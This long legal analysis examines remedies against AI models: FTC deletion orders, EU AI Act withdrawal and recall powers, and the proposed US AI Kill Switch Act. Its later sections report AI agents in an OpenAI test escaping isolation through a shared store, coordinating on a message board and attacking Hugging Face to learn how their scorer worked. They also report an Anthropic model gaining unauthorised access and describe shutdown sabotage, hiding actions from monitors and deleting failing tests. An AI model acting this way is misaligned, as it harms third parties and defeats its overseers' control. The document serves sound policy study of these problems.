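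The FTC has not always asked for deletion when it could have. In 2023, it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. Amazon used the recordings to train speech recognition. It agreed not to train on recordings once the law required their deletion, but it did not have to delete its existing models.

In 2024 the agency ordered deletion in cases against the location-data broker X-Mode, the online mental-health company Cerebral, and Avast, a security-software company that had sold its users' browsing histories. The latest orders on Wilf-Townsend's list, against the location-data companies Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, date from 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration.

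The FTC's new leadership appears less keen on deletion orders. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas. OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, Tech and Business' *Clarifai deletes 3M OkCupid photos after FTC privacy settlement* reports. Clarifai was not part of the settlement and may have deleted the models voluntarily.

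By then twelve years had passed since OkCupid handed over the photos. The other cases were also slow. Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores from about 2012 to 2020, and the final order came in 2024. Investigations like these suit a regulator that wants to deter companies from misusing data. After a serious incident, a government would need another power to stop the model while it investigated.

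### The FTC's authority

The FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices but contains little detail on how the agency should remedy them. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued that the power to require deletion comes from the FTC's general power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). She reasoned that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it.

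The FTC can issue an order through its own administrative process, as it did with Everalbum, or ask a federal court for a permanent injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, as it did with Rite Aid. The court weighs the interests of both sides and of the public. Unlike a private plaintiff, the FTC does not have to show an irreparable injury that money could not compensate.

When Wilf-Townsend's article appeared in 2025, no court had ruled on whether these powers extend to deleting a model. Almost all the companies had settled. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to court review of the order. The exception, Cambridge Analytica, had already gone out of business and did not contest the case. A developer that stood to lose a model worth billions of dollars would have a strong reason to challenge such an order in court.

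A company challenging a deletion order could cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not allow the FTC to recover money for past wrongs. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives that ruling because, although it is called disgorgement, it takes no money and prevents future use of the model. This seems right where the model continues to expose private information. It is less obvious where the company has stopped collecting data unlawfully and its model reveals nothing about anyone, because deletion then looks more like punishment for past conduct.

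Slaughter's phrase would also make an incident case harder for the FTC. If relief has to be tailored to the violation, the agency must first identify a violation, and a serious accident is not in itself illegal. The FTC would probably have to argue, as in the Rite Aid case, that the developer acted unfairly by releasing the model without reasonable safeguards. It would then have to explain why requiring better safeguards would not be enough.

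### Deletion powers in Europe and South Korea

The European Data Protection Board brings together the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. In its Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the board said that if a developer has processed personal data unlawfully to make a model, a national authority may be able to order the model itself erased, depending on the circumstances. Lee cites this as evidence that the remedy is spreading. The opinion interprets powers that the authorities already had. An authority could use them without the company's agreement, which the FTC has needed in practice, though the company could appeal to a court.

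In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the personal information of about 40 million users of Kakao Pay, a payment service, had gone to the Chinese payment company Alipay without the users' proper consent. Alipay had used the information to build a model that scored how likely each user was to have insufficient funds. According to Lee, the commission fined the companies that had transferred the information and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

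Ordering the model's destruction was straightforward because it had a single purpose and Alipay had built it with the data at issue. The commission also addressed its order to the company that held the model, whereas the FTC could only require Rite Aid to pass on instructions to others. The European and Korean powers both depend on a breach of privacy law. Regulators could use them to delete a dangerous model if its developer had mishandled personal data, but the danger would not be the legal reason.

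### When deletion is proportionate

The FTC's usual wording covers any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and argues that it can produce absurd results with large models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.2 million, or 0.000009% of that. If OpenAI had unlawfully used Shakespeare's works, or even a single 500-word blog post, the rule would require it to destroy GPT-4, although the model would be almost as good without them.

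In ordinary disgorgement, by contrast, a court takes from the wrongdoer only the profit that came from the wrong, and the claimant has to provide a reasonable estimate of that profit. Wilf-Townsend also worries that in private lawsuits, any author whose work was in the training data could threaten a company with the loss of its main product and demand a settlement unrelated to the harm suffered.

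Wilf-Townsend therefore proposes that a court first estimate how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If the data accounts for most of the value, as it probably did for Cambridge Analytica, deletion is appropriate. If it accounts for a small part, the court should consider how culpable the company was, whether the model will keep causing harm, and how much deleting it would hurt the company and everyone who relies on it. The court should also ask whether a milder order would work, such as one requiring filters on the model's answers, further training or a compulsory licence fee.

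One of Wilf-Townsend's analogies comes from property law. When someone builds a house that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land by honest mistake, courts often let the house stand and make the builder pay. They are much less forgiving if the builder knew. A developer that bought a huge dataset in good faith and later learned that a little of it was unlawful resembles the honest builder.

When a private claimant wins a deletion order, the company can pay the claimant not to enforce it, so a valuable model will often survive. A public agency cannot properly take payment to leave its order unenforced. Wilf-Townsend concludes that agencies should take extra care before ordering deletion.

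Lee, who teaches at George Washington University Law School, separates two reasons for deleting a model. Data-based deletion responds to how a company made the model and is meant to deprive the company of the gain, like the rule that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of a criminal trial. Use-based deletion responds to what the model does, even if the company made it lawfully. Lee compares it to recalling a defective product. One example is a tool that Amazon built to screen job applications, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon removed the bias against particular terms but could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways. It abandoned the tool, which had no other use that would be lost.

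A general-purpose model may discriminate when an employer uses it to screen applicants but work well when another company uses it to summarise email. Deleting the model would punish the second company for the first one's problem. Lee also notes that deletion can miss the wrongdoer entirely. For instance, a data supplier might break the law and lie about it to the developer, who then loses the model.

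### A lawfully trained model after a serious incident

Suppose a developer trains a leading model only on data it is entitled to use, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that shuts down a city's hospitals. Lee's data-based deletion does not apply because there is no unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend's first question weighs clearly against deletion because none of the model's value comes from such data. The decision then depends on the developer's conduct, the remaining danger and the alternatives to deletion.

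The main alternative to deleting a hosted model is suspending it, which stops further attacks just as completely if the suspension also covers use inside the company. Deletion also protects against theft of the weights, secret use by the developer, and a later decision to bring the model back. A court that followed Wilf-Townsend would have to find one of those dangers serious enough to justify destroying a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that thousands of businesses use. The case for deletion would be stronger if the developer had ignored repeated warnings or had already let a copy leak through poor security.

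Lee's approach depends on where the harm came from. If a criminal bypassed the model's safeguards and directed the attack, much of the fault lies with the criminal, and better safeguards may be enough. Anthropic took roughly this approach in June 2026, when it responded to the government's concerns about Fable 5 with a new classifier. If the model attacked the hospitals on its own while doing ordinary work, the fault is in the model, and the comparison with a defective product fits much better.

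Even then, a product recall normally requires a pattern of failures, which Lee treats as a useful limit on the remedy. That limit is sensible for biased hiring tools, which make many small mistakes, but much less attractive when one failure can kill hundreds of people. With an AI model, a regulator can look for a pattern without waiting for more victims. It can recreate the circumstances of the attack, run the model thousands of times and count how often it does the same thing. This is possible only while the weights exist, which is a good reason to preserve and suspend a model before deciding whether to destroy it.

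A mother sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, over her son's suicide and asked the court to order the destruction of its models. According to Lee, she argued that the company had trained its models on her son's conversations and that the chatbot was dangerous in foreseeable use. The second argument would apply equally to a lawfully trained model.

A government that decided to order the deletion of a dangerous model would need to change the FTC's wording, which covers every model "developed in whole or in part" using unlawfully obtained data. The government would want its order to cover the model's derivatives, including fine-tuned versions and models trained on its answers. But developers often use one model to produce training material for the next, so the same phrase could cover a company's whole range of later products, most of which might be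 harmless. An order could limit this by covering only derivatives that fail the same tests as the original.

### Retraining and machine unlearning

A narrower order would let the company keep a model but require it to remove whatever made the model unlawful or dangerous. If the problem is a particular set of data, the surest way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Nobody then has to work out whether some trace of the data remains. A full retraining is very expensive for a leading model, but the cost may be trivial for a small face-recognition model.

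Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the chosen data, without retraining it from scratch. In one common approach, the developer trains the model a little further to make it worse at predicting the text to be removed, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. This is difficult because a model doesn't store each document separately. Its weights combine what it learned from all of them, so an adjustment meant to remove one thing tends to damage others or leave traces of what it was meant to remove.

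Wilf-Townsend cites MUSE, a 2024 evaluation of unlearning in language models by Shi and colleagues. MUSE found that the methods generally failed to prevent private information from leaking and could make the models worse at other things. Lee is more hopeful and argues that even imperfect unlearning may sometimes be a better remedy than deletion, but describes the research as young and the techniques as hard to apply. Lee's argument has some force for privacy violations, because if one person's address is in a model that millions of people use, a method that makes the address very hard to extract may be good enough.

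Unlearning is a poor fit for the hospital attack because the developer would be trying to remove an ability, which may not come from any identifiable set of documents. A model that is good at finding software flaws learned much of that skill from ordinary code and from material that defenders use every day. Removing all of this material would ruin the model as a programming tool, but if the developer removed only the explicit descriptions of attacks, the model might still be able to infer the rest.

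Further training can also make a model refuse dangerous requests, and filters can block some of its answers. Lee favours such measures for general-purpose models because they leave harmless uses alone. Paul Ohm, a law professor, warns that they make bad outputs rarer but don't rule them out, especially when users are determined to get them. A court could accept occasional copyright violations and charge a fee for each one. Before relying on the same safeguards to stop a model from helping with an attack on hospitals, it would have to decide how often they may fail. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

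## The European Union's power to withdraw or recall a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can request that a developer restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It depends much less on where the training data came from than the model deletion orders issued by the FTC and South Korea's privacy regulator, which were based on companies' breaches of consumer or privacy law.

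### Separate rules for systems and models

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the products built on them, which it calls AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, but most people need other software, such as a chat interface, to use it. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale obey EU law, deal with systems under Articles 79 to 83. The Commission, through its AI Office, deals with models under Articles 91 to 93. The July 2026 amendments left all these articles unchanged.

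The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the national procedure. An authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market, or withdraws or recalls it, and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor any member state objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If there is an objection, the Commission decides under Article 81.

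The neighbouring articles cover special cases. Article 80 applies to systems that a company has wrongly classified as not high-risk, and Article 83 applies to formal failures such as a missing safety mark. Article 82 is the most relevant after an accident, because it lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

For now, national authorities can do little with this procedure. An explanatory recital reproduced by Springlex, an online copy of EU law, limits it to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. But the EU's July amendments postponed the main requirements until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, an authority could act against a system that scores citizens' social behaviour, or a chatbot that hides that it is a machine. An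 AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers would probably fit neither category.

The July amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office has the powers in the EU's general market surveillance law over the systems it supervises. The version of that law on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, lists "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable" among the corrective actions an authority may require.

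| | National authorities | AI Office | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts against | Other AI systems | Most systems built on the same company's model | General-purpose models |
| Main provisions | Articles 79 to 83 | Articles 75 to 75d | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 |
| Deadline for the company to act | At most 15 working days | A reasonable period set in the decision | None stated |
| Destruction | Possible under general product law | Possible under general product law | Not mentioned |
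| Penalty for refusal | Fines under national law, within the Act's limits | Fines, plus daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | A fine of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office probably could not use its power over a system to have the weights destroyed. A chatbot cannot work without its model, so the office could argue that destroying the product includes destroying the weights inside it. But the company could make the chatbot inoperable by disconnecting it from the model, and the office has to act proportionately. If the same weights ran a dozen other products, an order to destroy them would go far beyond the system under investigation.

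The AI Office can also require a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess whether an AI system complies with the Act, a power close to a preservation order. After an incident, the office could reasonably argue that "data" includes the version of the weights that was running at the time. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power for models, so the office might have to investigate a chatbot to preserve the model behind it.

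### How a case against a model would proceed

Suppose a general-purpose model on sale in Europe helps an attacker shut down a city's hospitals. The AI Office would normally begin by asking the developer for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, what information is required and by when, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The office can ask for the technical documents that the AI Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Here it would probably want the safety tests, records of the attack and a list of the model versions in use.

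According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may then evaluate the model itself, either because the developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. Systemic risks come from the most capable models and could cause harm at scale, for instance to public health or security. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the office, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry it out.

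The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it, at any level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from watching the tests and adjusting its answers, but it also removes records that could help trace a leak. Outside experts must maintain "appropriate" security, a word the regulation does not define. The regulation does not require the developer to hand over a copy of the model, so the safest arrangement would be to test it on the developer's own servers.

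Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case, and it can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks them. Anthropic's promises to the US Commerce Department in June 2026 also ended a dispute, but the department could enforce them only by threatening to restore the export controls. Most European cases that reach this stage will probably end in binding commitments, because a developer would rather add a safeguard than lose access to the European market.

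If the dialogue fails, the Commission can use the powers listed on its *Article 93* page. It may request that the developer comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the harsher measure has the looser condition. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while a request to withdraw or recall a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Since information requests, evaluations and dialogues are all optional, the wording would allow the Commission to request a recall as its first step.

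A developer would probably argue for a narrower reading, under which the Commission would first have to show that the developer had broken a rule. The recital that accompanies these powers, quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, presents withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce the Act's obligations. This reading may not protect the developer for long, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. After an attack on hospitals, the Commission could say that the developer had failed to do so.

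The same recital gives developers the procedural rights in the general market surveillance law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the developer at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Commerce gave Anthropic neither a hearing nor detailed reasons in June. But Article 93 sets no time limit for a withdrawal and no test for ending one, so a European developer could be just as unsure about what it had to do to get its model back on sale.

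In urgent cases, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight. This power is the closest European equivalent to the June 2026 order.

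The emergency power might not survive a challenge in court. It comes from procedural rules that the Commission wrote under a mandate in the Act to lay down detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures. A developer could therefore argue that blocking a product goes beyond procedure, and that only the European Parliament and the member states' governments could create such a power. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to base any fine on the underlying infringement.

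### Fines and court review

The European Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently refusing a request under Article 93, according to its *Article 101* page. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A company might still refuse if it earned far more than that from the model in Europe. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines. It is therefore doubtful that the Commission could charge a developer for each day of refusal, as the AI Office can for a system.

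Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer, which has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The developer can also see the documents the Commission relied on, with business secrets removed. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally see nearly all of the file under confidentiality terms. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

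The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but a developer that wants its model back on sale would need to challenge the Commission's request to withdraw it. The courts would probably accept such a challenge before any fine, because a company that can be fined for ignoring a request has effectively received an order. However, the courts annul only acts that have binding legal effects, and the Commission could argue that a request is not binding until a fine follows. If the courts agreed, a developer would have to disobey the request and risk the fine before a judge could rule on the withdrawal. Suing does not automatically suspend the request, so the developer would also have to ask the court for a temporary suspension.

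### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, although Article 93 applies both words to models. The obvious solution is to borrow those definitions for models. A withdrawal would then end a model's supply, and a recall would also deal with copies already supplied.

For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall have nearly the same effect, because a developer that cuts off customers' access ends both new sales and existing use. But Article 93 requests go only to the provider, which is normally the developer. If a cloud company such as Amazon also sells access to the model, the developer's power to end that access depends on its contract with the cloud company.

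The difference between a withdrawal and a recall matters when customers have their own copies of a model. If a French bank had licensed a model's weights and ran them on its own servers, a withdrawal would prevent the developer from licensing the model to anyone else but would leave the bank's copy in use. A recall would work only if the bank deleted or disabled every copy it had.

The Commission could reasonably request that the developer tell the bank to delete the model and confirm the deletion. It could not use Article 93 to order the bank to delete it, because that article and the fines in Article 101 apply only to providers. The borrowed definition also covers measures "aiming to" return or disable a product, which suggests that a developer does not have to guarantee the result. A developer that ended the licence and demanded deletion could argue that it had complied even if the bank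 ignored the demand. The FTC's order against Rite Aid had a similar limit.

A well-drafted licence would solve much of this problem. It could end automatically when a regulator recalls the model, and require the customer to delete every copy and certify the deletion. A developer could supply encrypted weights that stop working unless its server renews the key, though this would be little use if the customer had saved a decrypted copy. Without such licence terms, a national authority might have to act against the bank's own AI system under Article 79, which would require a separate evaluation and a finding that the system breaks the Act.

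Article 93 also doesn't explicitly extend a recall beyond "the model" to derivatives, such as versions that customers have fine-tuned or merged with other models. The Commission could try to cover these in its request, but a company that had changed the model substantially would have a good argument that it was now the provider of a different one. The Commission might then have to open a case against each such company. Article 93 doesn't mention custody or destruction either, so a request that the developer place its own weights in escrow or destroy them would have to count as a way of complying with the Act or reducing a systemic risk.

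### The limits of the EU market

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* page defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. The servers' location therefore does not matter. If a customer in Madrid uses a model that runs in Virginia, the developer is supplying the EU market and the Commission can request that it stop. The developer could comply by blocking European customers while serving everyone else from the same servers. Blocking users by country is much easier than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. A European order is therefore unlikely to lead to a worldwide shutdown like the one that followed the American order.

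A regional withdrawal helps more against some dangers than others. If a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, keeping it out of Europe protects Europeans, except those who disguise their location. If a model helps people break into computers, an attacker on another continent can still use it against a hospital in Lyon. The withdrawal might make matters worse, since European defenders would lose the model while foreign attackers kept it. The Commission could threaten a fine on worldwide turnover to persuade a developer to add safeguards everywhere, but Article 93 does not allow it to close the service to the rest of the world.

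The European Commission's authority is less clear over models used only inside the developer's own company. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Harmless internal uses are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that it has authority over a powerful model that a company uses only internally. This argument would be stronger for a laboratory in Paris than for one in San Francisco, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU.

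The EU also cannot yet withdraw or recall some older models. *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, from PPC Land, reports that full enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. Few of the leading models are that old, but businesses often keep using a model long after newer ones appear.

### The Commission's first requests

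Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview that the Commission had questioned selected developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered the protection of models from theft by people or other AI systems, and the physical security of the developers' infrastructure. The Commission also asked what access developers gave outside evaluators, whether they followed the evaluators' safety recommendations,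 and how they monitored models after release. It did not name the recipients. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

The questions about theft matter for any later recall because a developer can withdraw its own service but cannot switch off a stolen copy of the weights. The answers would also give the Commission some idea of which companies know where all their copies are. However, these are the companies' own accounts, and an evaluation with access to the hosting servers would be much better evidence.

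Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although it would need to establish that first before requesting a recall.

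Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that in October the Commission's AI Office questioned the two companies about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. One request concerned OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Perez puts the number of agents that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure at 700. The other request concerned an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

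Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The OpenAI case is difficult because the agents were in an internal test with reduced safeguards, so the Commission may have to show that OpenAI had placed the model on the EU market. If OpenAI had not, the Commission would have nothing to withdraw, even though the model had already attacked another company. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission as still questioning the two companies.

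### The developers' promise to withdraw models themselves

The EU also relies on developers to withdraw dangerous models without waiting for a request. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they are meeting their duties under the Act. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate steps, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

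Measure 4.2 reaches further than Article 93 because it covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. A signatory that found a risk unacceptable would therefore also have to consider what its own staff were doing with the model. The measure also outlines how a model can return to use, by letting the developer resume once a new assessment shows that the risk has become acceptable.

The July 2026 amendments describe the AI Act's codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and signing one does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. The Commission cannot fine a developer solely for breaking a commitment made in a code, but it must take code commitments into account when setting the amount of a fine. A developer may also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it meets its obligations.

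A more basic difficulty is that each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether a model meets them. As the dispute over Fable 5 showed, a developer and a government can judge the same risk very differently. A developer that judged a risk acceptable under Measure 4.2 could keep its model on sale unless the Commission overruled it under Article 93.

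## The AI Kill Switch Act and other emergency shutdown powers

No American law written for AI lets officials have a model withdrawn, as the European Commission can. On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls instead, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) to create such a power. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Vietnam, South Korea and China already have emergency powers over AI, though none of those powers mentions model weights.

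### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the copy dated 13 July that Lieu's office posted, applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

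If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released in June could not bring its developer within the bill, because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would have fallen outside the test in June 2026. The drafters presumably meant the combined revenue of a developer's large models. Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could settle the point, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

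A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model could also be a covered entity if it earned enough from those sales. The department could then send one order to Anthropic and another to Amazon, which would avoid the problem of a developer that cannot switch off copies on its partner's servers. Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website.

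### What companies must be able to do, and what counts as an incident

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. Stopping inference alone would halt even the developer's internal use of the model, which the June order largely did not affect. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

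Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The bill lists four kinds, and excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
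- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires any harm, and its thresholds are far below those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The loss-of-control category is very broad. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to report success is arguably also pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The definition would not prevent officials from trying to shut down a model for that, although they would seldom want to and an order has to be proportionate.

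The bill is much weaker against deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers and the model follows instructions, the most likely ground for an order is the second category, which requires deaths or large losses. The department must find that an incident "has occurred", and Perez objects that the power covers completed incidents but not imminent harm, which is an odd limit for an emergency power.

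### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the secretary of homeland security must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company must then carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a system automatically produces as it runs), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The bill combines a suspension order with a preservation order. It does not provide for escrow or seizure, and destroying the weights would breach the duty to preserve them.

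The department must also verify the company's confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Commerce Department's June letter required no inspection, and the FTC has mostly relied on companies' own statements that they had deleted their models.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the secretary decides. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of its issue. This is better protection than Anthropic had in June, when the export-control statute ruled out most ordinary challenges.

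Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in both cases after notice and a hearing. At the higher rate, a company would owe $600 million after a month, and the total would keep growing. It is doubtful that the EU's fine would also keep growing. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming operation, as Perez points out. A suspension could last until the secretary lifted it or a court struck it down.

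Stopping the model may also fail to stop an AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps. Perez identifies six places to interrupt an agent, often controlled by different companies: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If the developer stops the model, instructions the agent has already issued may still go through, and the agent's program keeps running on another company's server. H.R. 9917 does not deal with the servers, chips or power supply, and does not set the order of its measures.

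### Progress in Congress

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists at least eleven cosponsors as of 5 October, two of them Republicans. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the final weeks of the current session. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses in January and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. By then Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will have the majority, so a second attempt would start from a stronger position.

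### Would the bill have covered the OpenAI incident?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

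According to the investigations that Perez summarises, OpenAI meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another. The agents found they could communicate through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not change. They set up a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the agents' automated scorer worked.

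Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office puts the delay at nearly two weeks in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, perhaps counting from an earlier point in the breach.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to this incident and to the trouble over Fable 5. The bill's text fits neither case well. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, nobody had reported deaths or damage, and the evidence came from Amazon's researchers, whose work might count as structured testing.

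The exclusion for testing is the main obstacle in OpenAI's case. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes the company's description of the episode as part of an "internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of that evaluation, since they were still trying to score well on it. The department would answer that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

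The department has the better argument. Developers need to be able to stage sabotage attempts in a laboratory without risking a shutdown order, but an attack on another company's computers is no longer a laboratory test. If the exclusion still applied, it would protect a developer from an order even when its test had gone badly wrong. A company facing a shutdown would still litigate the point.

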